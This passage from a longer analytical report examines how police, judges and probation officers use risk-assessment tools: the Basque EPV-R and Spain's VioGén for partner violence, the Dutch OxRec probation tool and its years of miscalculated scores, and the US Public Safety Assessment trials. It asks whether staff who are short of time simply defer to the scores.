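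The developers checked whether officers agree by having two of them independently score the same 72 cases. The correlation between their totals was 0.73, which is respectable for research but means that a man's score depends partly on which officer scores him. COP recommended a manual with worked examples, which the scale lacked. The officers in Calvo Marugay's study also complained about ambiguous items.

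A judge also cannot see how many answers were missing. *Comparison of methods for dealing with missing values in the EPV-R* (Paniagua, Amor and colleagues, 2017) shows that this was a serious problem in the 2008 data. Of 1,862 questionnaires, only 450 were complete. Another 765 had enough answers for the revised scoring rules, which require at least 12 of the 20 items and at least 6 of the 11 most heavily weighted ones. The remaining 647, more than a third, were too incomplete to score. Officers most often lacked answers about the man's past violence, his psychiatric history, his cruelty and the way he justified his behaviour. More staff would not necessarily have helped, because other institutions hold some of this information, and officers told Calvo Marugay that they did not receive enough of it.

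The revised scale fills gaps as if the missing answers resembled the ones the officer has. Suppose an officer can answer eight of the eleven 3-point items, and four of the answers are "yes". The official table raises the man's score from 12 to 18 to allow for the three missing answers, and the judge sees only the final result.

Filling in missing answers with averages seems to do little harm on its own, though critics worry about the practice. Paniagua and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases, deleted answers in a realistic pattern and compared the filled-in scores with the true ones. The method put 94 percent of the high-risk cases in the right band and the rest in the moderate band. It classified 84 percent of the moderate cases correctly, and on average it slightly overestimated the risk. The calculation is also complicated enough that someone doing it by hand could get it wrong. The bigger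 problem for a judge is not knowing whether a low score is based on twenty answers or twelve.

The term "low risk" can also mislead. The developers compared men whom the police already had on file for partner violence, so a low score means low relative to that group. In the development sample, more than one in six men below the cutoff had committed severe violence. A judge who has never seen that figure might reasonably take "low" to mean there is little to worry about.

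### María's case

María had received no death threats and did not believe her life was in danger, so she scored zero on two items worth 3 points each. García Marcos described what appears to be the same case to AlgorithmWatch. The man watched the woman from a bench in front of her house and rang her bell at night, waking her and her daughter. García Marcos granted a protection order despite the low score.

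Valdivia and colleagues write that the tool did not take the stalking into account, but the published questionnaire does contain an item on recent harassment of the victim or breach of a restraining order, worth 2 points out of 48. A man who harasses his former wife (2 points), has recently separated from her (1 point) and is intensely controlling (3 points) gets 6 points, which is still in the low band.

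María's answers are not public, so it is unclear whether the officer left the harassment item at zero or the other items outweighed it. García Marcos's explanation fits the second possibility. He says the scale gives a lot of weight to weapons and signs of physical violence, which makes it less reliable when there is no record of either. Adding a question about stalking would not solve that problem.

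The police report gave the judge the context of the complaint as well as the score. The case reached the court as low risk, although the officers could have raised the risk level themselves if the rule Fernandez describes already applied in 2018. They may have trusted the score, or they may have disagreed with the judge about the danger.

A low score can also make a judge's work harder. García Marcos pointed out that a defence lawyer can use it to argue against restrictions, and a judge who does not know how the police arrived at the score will struggle to answer. Lawyers cannot question a number in a report the way they can question a witness about an opinion.

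### What the developers say in their defence

The developers disclosed the weakness of their scale in their 2009 paper, which states that a cutoff of 10 misses about half of the severe aggressors and explains what would happen at higher and lower cutoffs. Valdivia and colleagues quote its description of the choice as a "reasonable equilibrium" between detecting severe aggressors and not labelling unnecessarily many other men as severe. The critics reject that balance, but they could do so because the developers had published the figures, and they praise this openness.

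The developers also say that users should be adequately trained, treat the result as a snapshot and combine it with other information. Echeburúa and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment after a new complaint, after a considerable time or when circumstances change. A judge who reads the score alongside the woman's testimony and disagrees with the score, as García Marcos did, is using the scale much as its developers intended.

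This is a good defence of the scale but a weaker one of how institutions use it. COP notes there is no formal accreditation for users, and García Marcos says nobody had told him how the scale worked. A judge with an hour to decide may also have little other information to combine with the score. The developers asked for trained users with access to other evidence, and an overstretched institution is likely to lack both.

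The police defend the scale by its results. Fernandez calls its introduction a success because nobody under the force's protection has been murdered since 2011. AlgorithmWatch found that 20 women were killed in gender violence cases in the Basque Country between 2011 and 2020, but the statistics do not record whether they had police protection. Even if none of them did, Fernandez's claim would be weak evidence that the scale works. Underestimating a woman's risk is most dangerous when it leaves her with too little protection or none, and a count of murders among protected women could miss her.

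### How often do Basque judges follow the score?

Nobody knows what happened. Valdivia and colleagues rely on the developers' data and on the account of a single judge, who is also one of the paper's three authors. They acknowledge that his view may not be representative, that they did not study how well the scale works for the police, and that no data exist to show whether its errors have put women at risk. In the one case they describe in detail, a judge overrode the score, which shows that a judge can do so but not how many others went along with it.

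There is reason to suspect that some do not. The psychologist Ujue Agudo told AlgorithmWatch about an experiment in which people given wrong advice by a risk tool doubted themselves and changed their judgement, rather than accepting the advice blindly. Her participants were not Basque judges, though, and a judge with 14 years' experience, like García Marcos, may be harder to unsettle.

The court files could provide a better answer. They should contain the judge's decision and the risk level, since the police send the risk level in every case. Researchers could count how often judges grant protection orders to women with low scores, and whether they do so less often when they have only an hour.

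## Do Spanish police question the VioGén score?

Everywhere in Spain except the Basque Country and Catalonia, the police score reports of partner violence with VioGén, which the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007. By November 2024, it held more than 100,000 cases that the police were still following, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officers' 95 percent acceptance rate for its scores does not prove that the software now makes the decision, as critics claim it does, and the figure is older than most people who quote it suggest.

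### From 35 answers to a level of protection

When a woman reports a partner or former partner, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The indicators cover the violence, the man's behaviour and history, the woman's circumstances and her own view of the danger. The software gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of technology, lists the cutoffs for the version introduced in 2016. Out of a possible 77 points, a case counted as low risk above 9.4, medium above 21.9, high above 34.7 and extreme above 45.3. Lower scores counted as negligible risk. Since 2019 the software has also calculated the risk of homicide separately, and the result can raise the risk level automatically.

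The ministry's 2018 handbook, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, lists the measures police must take at each level. *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género* (San Martín Segura, 2023) gives the deadlines for repeat assessments. The shares in the last column are official figures that Eticas compiled.

| Level | Main police measures | Next assessment within | Share of active cases, 2021 |
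|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Advice on rights and self-protection | 90 days | 45.3% |
| Low | 24-hour contact number, occasional phone calls, a warning to the man that she has police protection | 60 days | 41.8% |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home and workplace, an escort to court if needed | 30 days | 12.0% |
| High | Frequent patrols, pressure on her to move to a shelter or to relatives, occasional checks on the man's movements | 7 days | 0.8% |
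| Extreme | Permanent guard, close monitoring of the man | 72 hours | 0.02% |

At the end of each VioGén assessment, the officer records whether he or she agrees with the result. An officer who disagrees can choose another level but has to give reasons. Under the rules in force since 2019, officers may raise the level but never lower it, according to San Martín Segura. The 2018 handbook doesn't mention this limit and has officers choose whichever level seems most appropriate, so the ministry may have tightened the rule in between. A repeat assessment can still lower a woman's level.

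### How the score rations police time

VioGén saves police time mainly after a woman has made her report, when they have to decide which women to visit and which to phone. Taking her through the report and the form still takes at least a couple of hours, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Francisco Javier Curto, a police commander in Seville, said in a New York Times investigation that The Star carried in 2024 that his province gets about 20 new cases a day and that he has neither the staff nor the budget to protect every woman.

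VioGén's developers took the resources available for protection into account when they set the cutoffs. Eticas reports that they wanted few false negatives at the bottom of the scale, most of the serious cases towards the top, and an overall distribution in proportion to those resources.

Eticas goes further and claims that VioGén gives out only as many extreme scores as the police have the budget for, so that a budget cut would directly reduce women's chances of protection. That doesn't follow, because a cutoff of 45.3 points stays the same until someone changes it, whatever happens to the budget. The share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from 5.8 percent (about 3,000 cases) in 2015 to 12.9 percent (almost 9,000) in 2021, and the police had to find the patrols for them.

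It is doubtful that Spanish police are able to question the score. Some 27,000 officers were following VioGén cases in 2021, but only about 2,000 of them specialised in gender violence, or one specialist for every 35 active cases. A police union told the Times reporters that in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 women. The 2004 law behind VioGén also called for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors to assess these cases. According to AlgorithmWatch, Spain set up several teams, then cut the programme sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. As in the Basque Country, the police were left to assess cases with a form instead of a team of specialists.

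### Where the 95 percent comes from

Eticas and the ministry's handbook both take the figure of about 95% from a doctoral thesis that Zurita Bayona completed at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid in 2014. San Martín Segura notes that the thesis contains an empirical study of how the police used the forms up to December 2013. The handbook cites the figure, "of the order of 95%", for officers' answers to the question at the end of the assessment, so it measures how often officers confirmed the automatic result on the screen.

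In 2016 the ministry replaced the form those officers were using, and it revised the form again in 2019. Nobody appears to have published a newer count. Officials told the Times reporters in 2024 that the police accept about 95 percent of scores, but they gave no date or sample, so they may have been repeating the old number. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025) still attributes the figure to the 2014 study. Eticas at one point writes 95 percent of officers instead of 95 percent of cases, which is a different claim because a few sceptical officers could make most of the changes.

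### Agreement, deference or lack of time?

High agreement is ambiguous with any tool, but it is harder to interpret with VioGén because the officer who accepts the score also filled in the form, and some of the indicators, such as "exaggerated" jealousy, are matters of opinion. An officer who is worried about a woman can mark a doubtful indicator as present, get a higher score and then agree with it. The handbook contains a hint of something like this. Repeat assessments from late 2016 produced a somewhat different spread of risk levels than the developers had found earlier, and the handbook attributed the difference largely to specialised officers using the system according to their own judgement and experience.

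An officer who thinks a score is too high, however, must now accept it. In both cases the records show agreement, even though the officer either steered the result or disagreed with it.

Eticas interprets the 95 percent figure as evidence that officers are delegating their own agency to the system. The procedure encourages this because officers must give reasons only when they disagree with the score, and raising the risk level means more patrols for their colleagues. Eticas recommends that officers justify the level in writing every time, even when they accept the score. This would remove the incentive to click "agree", but it would add paperwork to every case.

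Lack of time is the explanation that matters most for the efficiency paradox, but the evidence for it is thin. Eticas cites a 2020 publication by Estévez Mendoza, which says officers relied more on the automatic result as the pandemic increased their workload. Eticas first presents this as a suggestion and regrets having no data on how workload affects women's protection, but in its findings it states as fact that overloaded officers raise fewer scores. It gives no figures in either place. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers on how officers use VioGén because nobody has done the studies.

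More police discretion would not help every woman. One of the women Eticas interviewed said officers in one city refused to take her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. She travelled to another city, where the police treated her well and VioGén rated her high risk.

### What the deaths show about the ranking

Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed 247 women whom the police had already assessed with VioGén. That is about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women who had reported violence. The ministry refused to disclose the 247 scores, so the Times reporters used reports that a judicial agency had published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. These contained the scores of 98 women who later died, and 55 of those scores were negligible or low.

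Most women are at those two levels, so most deaths could occur there even if the ranking were good. Those deaths therefore don't by themselves show that the tool fails more often than it works.

| | Negligible or low | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|
| Active cases, 2015 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Active cases, 2021 | 87.1% | 12.9% |
| Women later killed (98 cases) | 56.1% | 43.9% |

If the scores were unrelated to the danger, between 85 and 92 of the 98 women would be expected to have been at the two lowest levels, but only 55 were. Relative to the number of active cases, deaths were between 5 and 13 times as common at medium risk or above as at the two lowest levels.

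This calculation is rough, and the true ratio could well be lower. The official shares count the cases open at a given time, but women at the higher levels are reassessed within days and often move down. A chief inspector in Málaga told the BBC that nine or ten women a month are rated extreme in her area alone, while the 2021 figures imply only about 14 open extreme cases in the whole country. The share of women ever rated medium or above must therefore be larger than the table suggests. However, police protection presumably prevented some killings among women with high scores, and without it the ratio would have been higher. The ministry adds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

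VioGén's cutoffs left 55 women who were in mortal danger with little more than advice and phone calls. Their deaths don't show that VioGén ranks women badly, but even a good ranking doesn't solve this problem.

Repeat violence is a better test of the score than homicide because it is much more common. According to the ministry, about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk have reported new harm. The rate is higher for the low-risk group, as it should be, but the ministry's figures, as the Times reported them, omit the follow-up period and the rates at the higher risk levels. Eight percent is also high for a level called negligible. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study in which VioGén's developers measured its ability to rank cases at between 0.66 and 0.80, which is about as good as the American pretrial tools or a little better.

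Homicide may be too rare to predict in a way the police can act on. In the poster, Martinez, Garcia and colleagues work through the numbers for the homicide calculation added in 2019. Each year, men kill about 16 women who had already reported them, and the calculation would pick out 13 of these at best. But in 2024 it was flagging almost 11,000 cases at a time. Even if all 13 women were among them, the police would have to guard more than 800 women for each one whose partner was going to kill her.

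The ministry prefers to cite the fall in repeat attacks, from 40 percent of cases to 15 percent since 2007. VioGén may have contributed to this. But Spain was also creating specialised courts, prosecutors and police units in those years, and no comparable region went without them, so the score's effect is unknown.

### Lobna Hemid and Stefany González Escarramán

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a wooden shoe rack in an apartment outside Madrid and beat her with one of the pieces. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her low risk, and the officers accepted the rating. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

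The police had missed information that might have changed the score. Neighbours had heard Hemid's screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but both told the Times that the police never interviewed them. The police wrote in a report that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. An officer with more time might have interviewed the neighbours the next day.

The low score also seems to have mattered after the interview. A judge granted Hemid a restraining order within days, so the court did not treat the score as decisive. Her husband ignored the order and moved to within 500 metres of her. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told the police would do nothing because she had a low risk score. If that is accurate, a score meant for setting priorities became a reason to ignore new facts. The breach should have led to a new assessment.

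Stefany González Escarramán's case is harder to blame on haste. In 2016 her husband punched her in the face, choked her and threw objects, one of which hit their three-year-old child. Police near Seville interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he killed her. In 2020 her family won a judgment against the state for failing to assess the danger and protect her properly.

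AlgorithmWatch describes another case, in which a mother in Castellón asked a court in 2018 to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because of a low VioGén score, and seven months later the man killed both girls. San Martín Segura points out that the police forms were never meant to inform judges. The designers built the first assessment as a quick screening tool, and the ministry advises caution about using it in court. The police still send the result to the court, where it becomes part of the file.

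Other judges do depart from the score. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who sits in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that VioGén is only one thing she considers. She sometimes grants orders to women rated at negligible or low risk, and sometimes sees no danger where the score is medium or high. As with the police, nobody has counted how often this happens.

### An audit without the data

In 2018 Eticas offered to carry out a free, confidential internal audit of VioGén. The ministry never took up the offer, so Eticas audited the system from outside. It interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, whom it found through a survivors' foundation, and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80 percent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had filled it in straight after an assault, while in shock, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and ended up in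 hospital. Eticas acknowledges that its sample can't represent all women in the system, but the interviews are good evidence of how unreliable the answers behind a score can be.

The statistical part is weaker. Eticas looked at 126 women whose partners had killed them between 2009 and 2019 after an earlier police report. It found that 71 had no protection order and counted them as VioGén's false negatives. (The other 55, who did have an order, are not the 55 women in the Times investigation.) But judges decide whether to grant protection orders, and they don't always follow the score. Hemid got a restraining order despite her low score, so Eticas would have counted hers as a case that VioGén had recognised.

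The audit's most striking claim is that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children. For this claim, the audit again used court orders in place of scores, and its sample included only 21 women without children. Six of them had an order, compared with 48 of the 100 mothers. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit when the BBC asked him about it: "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" He is right about the statistics, but his ministry withheld the data. He also worries that an outside audit could endanger the women whose cases are on file. That risk is a reason to choose the auditors carefully and remove the names, but it hardly justifies having no independent audit.

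### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 the government announced a new version, VioGén 2, which officials described as a long-planned update. The software would no longer rate any woman as facing no risk. Officers would have to enter more information about each case, agencies would share information more easily, and some women would get personalised protection plans. The announcement, as The Star reported it, did not include more staff or any change to officers' power to override the score.

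Abolishing the lowest risk level answers an old complaint from victims' groups, who say that reporting a violent man is itself dangerous, but it also creates work. In 2021 about 31,000 active cases were at that level. If the police moved them all to low risk under the existing rules, they would have to phone each woman regularly and reassess her case every 60 days instead of every 90. They would do some 60,000 extra assessments a year, each with a longer form. Unless the ministry also finds more staff, officers will probably have less time for work that isn't on the form, such as talking to the neighbours.

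That same January, a woman called Lina reported her former partner to the police in Benalmádena, on the south coast, and VioGén rated her medium risk. A court refused her a restraining order. On 9 February, before her 30-day follow-up was due, she died in a fire at her home, and the police arrested her former partner. When the BBC reported on her death later in 2025, the negligible level was still in use, though the ministry planned to abolish it.

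## How did errors in a Dutch probation tool go unnoticed for years?

From 2018, Dutch probation officers had to use a risk-assessment tool called OxRec whenever they advised on a suspect or offender. The software never calculated a score correctly in all that time, as the Justice and Security Inspectorate discovered in 2025. Eticas had to audit VioGén without its data, but the Dutch inspectors could read OxRec's source code and version history. Their report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), therefore describes the software's errors precisely. It contains much less about the consequences for suspects and the public, because the inspectors did not study how the errors affected advice or sentences.

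### From the probation officer to the judge

When a prosecutor asks for advice about a suspect, a probation officer reads the file, talks to the suspect and often to relatives or friends, and reviews nine areas of the suspect's life, such as housing, money and addiction. The officer then fills in OxRec, which uses 13 characteristics, including age, sex, income, drug misuse, earlier violent convictions and a score for the person's neighbourhood. OxRec estimates the chance of any new offence and of a violent one, within one year and within two years. For any new offence, a chance below 30 percent counts as low risk and above 50 percent as high. For violent offences, the cutoffs are 10 and 30 percent.

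The software copies the percentage and the risk level into the officer's report. The prosecutor can use the report to decide what sentence to request, and the judge can use it to decide on detention, a sentence, or conditions such as treatment. In *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing note for the responsible state secretary, the justice ministry acknowledges that probation advice influences such decisions. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. Officers used the tool more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

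### Three faults in the code

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. The inspectors traced three programming faults back to its introduction in 2018:

- The programmers had swapped the two formulas, so the software gave prisoners scores that were too low and other people scores that were too high.
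- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been in prison at all.
- The weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users' scores too low.

The swap mattered far more than the wrong drug weight, which on its own only lowers a 50 percent risk to roughly 48 percent in a model of this kind.

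Misclassifying short-term prisoners did no harm as long as the formulas were swapped. The software classified a man who had served four months as a non-prisoner and applied the formula stored for non-prisoners, which was really the one for prisoners, so he got the right formula by accident. The justice ministry told parliament in its response to the report, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), that the probation service had corrected the swap in autumn 2025. The letter does not mention a correction for short-term prisoners. If the service corrected only the swap, the software began applying the wrong formula to them that autumn.

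### What the 21 percent measures

The inspectors estimated the effect of the errors with a simulation. They listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each score twice, once with the published formulas and once as the probation service's software did.

| Risk level from the Dutch software | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as with the published formulas | 78.8% | 94.2% |
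| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The widely reported finding that about 21 percent of results would have fallen in another risk category refers to possible combinations of offender characteristics. The appendix on methods describes no weighting by how common each combination is among real people. In an unweighted list of all combinations, half of the imaginary offenders would have a severe mental illness such as psychosis, far more than in any real caseload.

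The same problem affects the finding that the software usually underestimated risk. In the simulation, it underestimated the risk of general reoffending in 75 percent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, while the overestimates averaged 6.2 points. OxRec's form has four categories for time in prison, and three of them are for people who served six months or more. If the simulation gave the four equal weight, three-quarters of its simulated people had served that long, and the swap pushed their scores down. That alone could explain the 75 percent. Many of the people probation officers assess are suspects or have never been in prison, and the swap pushed their scores up. Among real cases, overestimates may therefore have been at least as common as underestimates.

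The simulation also tests OxRec against the published formulas, which the Dutch service could not lawfully use in full. The Swedish version took into account whether a person had a migration background or a severe mental illness. The Dutch version leaves out both. It gives everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had one, and it assumes that nobody is severely mentally ill. The simulation counts any resulting difference as an error. But the service left out migration background deliberately, because using it would, as the inspectors themselves say, breach the Dutch constitution. The ministry is therefore wrong to attribute the whole 21 percent to faults in the software, since part of it comes from this omission.

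The 21 percent figure does not include other weaknesses. Eleven of the 13 characteristics are defined differently than in the Swedish study. Having a job, for instance, originally meant at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. A score can also match the published formula and still be a bad prediction.

The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), reports errors in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", without explaining why this differs from 21 percent. The inspectors may have rounded up, or counted every case in which at least one of the two risk levels was wrong. That share would be between 21 and 27 percent, depending on how far the two kinds of error overlap. The word "recommendations" is a mistake, because the simulation contained none. In the simulation, the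 errors changed the risk level for general reoffending in about 21 percent of possible combinations of answers, but the share among real people is unknown.

### Why nobody noticed

The errors went unnoticed for years mainly because nobody had the job of looking for them. Three separate organisations do probation work in the Netherlands, and the inspectors found that no person or committee among them was responsible for the tool. Knowledge of it was scattered, and the software tests were inadequate. Waarmaarraar.nl's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering* quotes Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate, who blames a lack of checks and expertise.

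OxRec's formulas are public, so a programmer could easily have checked the tool by working out one prisoner's score by hand and comparing it with the score on the screen. Before the service introduced the tool, it commissioned a study in which the developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people. They found that it greatly overestimated reoffending, so they lowered all its predictions by a constant factor. But the study tested the formula on research data, so it could not show whether programmers would later implement the formula correctly, and the service did not repeat it.

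Probation officers were in a poor position to find the faults. They could not see the weights, so they could not tell what had raised or lowered a score. An officer who sees a score of 34 percent has no reason to suspect that it should be 39. Officers also often don't find out whether the people they assessed reoffended. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who caught many wrong scores, could at least check a score against the original records.

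Officers could have corrected for one of the errors. They often know when a suspect has psychosis, and could have raised the risk level if someone had explained that OxRec assumes nobody has such an illness. The inspectors concluded that officers did not learn enough about the tool to judge when it was unreliable.

Outside scrutiny did not expose the faults either. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The service and the minister rejected this, and the service did not measure whether the tool discriminated. Measuring this might also have uncovered the swapped formulas, since researchers would have had to look closely at the scores. The inspectorate had also examined probation advice after OxRec's introduction, in *Op maat adviseren*, and found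 it generally good. It relied on interviews, documents and 58 case files, which would not normally reveal an error in a formula.

### The developer's reply to earlier criticism

Seena Fazel, who led OxRec's development, replied to Van Dijck in a 2020 article written with Maas and Legters. They wrote that the neighbourhood score changes a person's predicted risk by only 0 to 2 percent on average. The inspectors argue that a characteristic with so little effect probably adds little accuracy, so it is hard to justify using one that may act as a stand-in for ethnic origin. They raise the same concern about income, whose effect on the predictions nobody has measured.

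The article also defended using OxRec alongside an officer's assessment, on the grounds that the combination can lead to better advice than the officer's expertise alone. That argument is reasonable for a tool that works as its designers intended, but not for the Dutch software. Fazel's published formulas were not to blame for the swap, and the inspectors say they are not judging the scientific quality of the tools themselves.

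The developers share some responsibility for the missing characteristics because they chose the figure of 30.75 percent. Filling a gap with an average is normal when researchers test a model on a whole population, but it produces errors when an officer applies the model to one person. The inspectors say the weights should have been re-estimated without the missing characteristics. In their 2019 study, Fazel and his colleagues did acknowledge that the changed definitions might have made the predictions worse.

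### "As reliable as tossing a coin"

The training material said that OxRec supplemented rather than replaced officers' judgement, and officers could formally depart from its result if they gave reasons. But a training podcast also told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and that they should not simply disregard OxRec.

The comparison made the tool look better than it was. In the Dutch study, OxRec scored 0.68 for its ability to rank cases, down from 0.75 in Sweden. That is better than a coin toss, which would score 0.5, but the inspectors classify it as limited. The score also applies only to the published formula, and nobody had tested the version officers used.

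The podcast also discusses an officer who thinks the risk is medium when OxRec rates it as low. It suggests that the officer could check whether the score is only one or two points below medium and adjust their judgement accordingly. The inspectors read this as encouragement to adopt the tool's result. The advice was also bad because the software's average error for general reoffending was around five points.

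The order of the steps gave the score further influence. The software showed the officer OxRec's result and immediately prompted them for a final judgement. The inspectors warn that this could bias the judgement towards the score. Prompting officers for their own estimate first would have reduced this risk and recorded what they thought before they saw the score.

In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgements matched OxRec's result in 78 percent of cases. Nothing links the other 22 percent to the 21 percent of wrong risk levels, so the figures don't show whether officers were catching the errors. The inspectors could not determine what officers would have decided without the tool. In interviews with five of them, officers said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, meant they had to think and explain less, and could settle a doubtful case. Some also said that they still had to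 justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score.

A 2021 study at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which the inspectors cite, is somewhat better evidence. It found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history most influenced officers' final judgements of general reoffending, though the score was not decisive. For violent reoffending, OxRec was the most important factor. These findings are consistent with substitution in some cases but, like high agreement, do not prove it.

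Two successive state secretaries have told parliament that it is impossible to establish afterwards whether the faults led to different advice. Van Bruggen (2026) explains in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that advice always rests on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct. That is right for an individual suspect, but researchers could still look for an effect across the whole caseload. The inspectors say that the service could have retrained OxRec with data it had collected since 2018, so many of the officers' answers are presumably still on file. Researchers could recalculate the scores, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in Allegheny County, and check whether officers departed from the wrong scores more often than from the correct ones. They could also check whether officers judged prisoners more harshly after the service corrected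 the swap.

### Was OxRec meant to save staff?

The probation service said it wanted assessments to be more objective, with officers relying less on gut feeling, and it described the tool as a mirror for their own judgement. It did not introduce OxRec to address a staff shortage, so the case is not a straightforward example of the efficiency paradox.

However, *Op maat adviseren*, for which the inspectorate interviewed 151 probation staff during the pandemic, found that the service did not have enough people to write all the reports prosecutors wanted before a suspect's first appearance in front of a judge. These early reports were often due the next day, and officers usually had no time to read the file before they met the suspect. Officers felt pressure to produce many reports quickly, and the next assignment was waiting as soon as they finished one. Conditions were better for the main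 hearing, for which they generally had several weeks. The inspectorate urged the minister to provide enough capacity.

Neither inspection examined whether officers followed OxRec more closely when they were short of time. The probation service could find out by comparing how often officers agreed with the tool in next-day reports and in reports that took weeks. The Dutch case shows that training and software design can give a tool considerable influence, but without that comparison it is unclear how much a shortage of time adds.

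OxRec may have saved time. The ministry's response lists efficiency and consistency among its benefits but doesn't give the number of hours saved. Part of any saving came from neglecting regular validation and proper software tests, which the probation service was not paying for. The service has since asked the ministry for money to fix these problems.

### Seven months to switch it off

The inspectors told the probation service about their first findings in July 2025. They thought it logical to fix all the software faults as soon as possible, or to suspend OxRec if that took too long. But the service had told them that a suspension would have very harmful operational consequences, a claim they did not investigate.

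The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times in the seven months after the warning, though for part of that period the formulas were no longer swapped. Van Bruggen defended the delay, writing that the change looked small but affected the daily work of many officers, and that the service needed time to agree on new procedures to protect the quality of its advice.

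This is hard to reconcile with the description of OxRec as a mirror. If officers had already formed their own judgement before they looked at the score, they should have been able to manage without it fairly quickly. The delay suggests that the service had come to depend on OxRec, at least as a fixed step in its procedure. It does not prove that officers had lost the ability to assess risk. The organisation that warned of operational harm would have had to do the extra work itself, and it gave no figures.

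During the pause, officers still advise on the risk of reoffending. They use the same structured questionnaire as before, and the ministry says that a second reader or review by colleagues will protect quality in place of OxRec. If a colleague spent an extra 15 minutes on each of 43,500 reports, the service would need almost 11,000 extra hours a year, the work of six or seven people. But according to *Op maat adviseren*, colleagues already read nearly every report before it went out, so the safeguard may largely have been in place already.

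Three weeks into the pause, Van Bruggen gave parliament no figures on delays, workload or the quality of advice. She expected to report on progress in the autumn of 2026. The ministry wants officers to use OxRec again once the service has made all the improvements, including a full software check and an investigation of whether the tool discriminates.

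## Do judges follow risk scores when they are short of time?

The best evidence against the efficiency paradox is that American judges often overrule risk scores. This evidence is stronger than any from Spain or the Netherlands because researchers in Wisconsin and Utah chose at random which cases came with a score, then compared the judges' decisions. But none of the American studies compares busy judges with less busy ones, so they leave open whether overworked judges usually defer to a score, even though judges in general do not.

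### Bail and the Public Safety Assessment

Soon after the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge has to decide whether that person can go home until the case is over. The judge can release the person on a promise to come back to court, add conditions such as monitoring, or set cash bail, which the person has to deposit before leaving jail. The main risks of release are that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. Because the person has not been convicted, courts are supposed to avoid jail unless those risks are high.

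The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates each of the two risks from 1 to 6 and adds a warning flag for violence. Its nine factors are the person's age and eight facts about criminal history. A separate local formula combines the scores with the county's own policies to produce a recommendation, which the judge can follow, change or ignore.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the foundation Arnold Ventures and the researchers it funded wanted a risk-assessment tool that would work without an "expensive and potentially legally fraught interview" with the arrested person. A clerk can fill in the resulting tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), from court records. This saves time for the staff who would otherwise conduct interviews, but not for the judge, who still has to make the decision and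 now has one more document to read.

Judges have reason to want a shortcut. Bail hearings are usually brief, and *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes American judges as increasingly "managerial", relying on information systems to get through growing caseloads on limited budgets. Bail courts are therefore a reasonable place to look for evidence that people copy a score when they are short of time.

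### The Dane County trial

In mid-2017, Dane County, Wisconsin, began an experiment on its bail hearings. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but the court commissioner running the hearing received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, so prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers. The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job and family, usually based on an interview with a paralegal, so the PSA had not done away with interviews.

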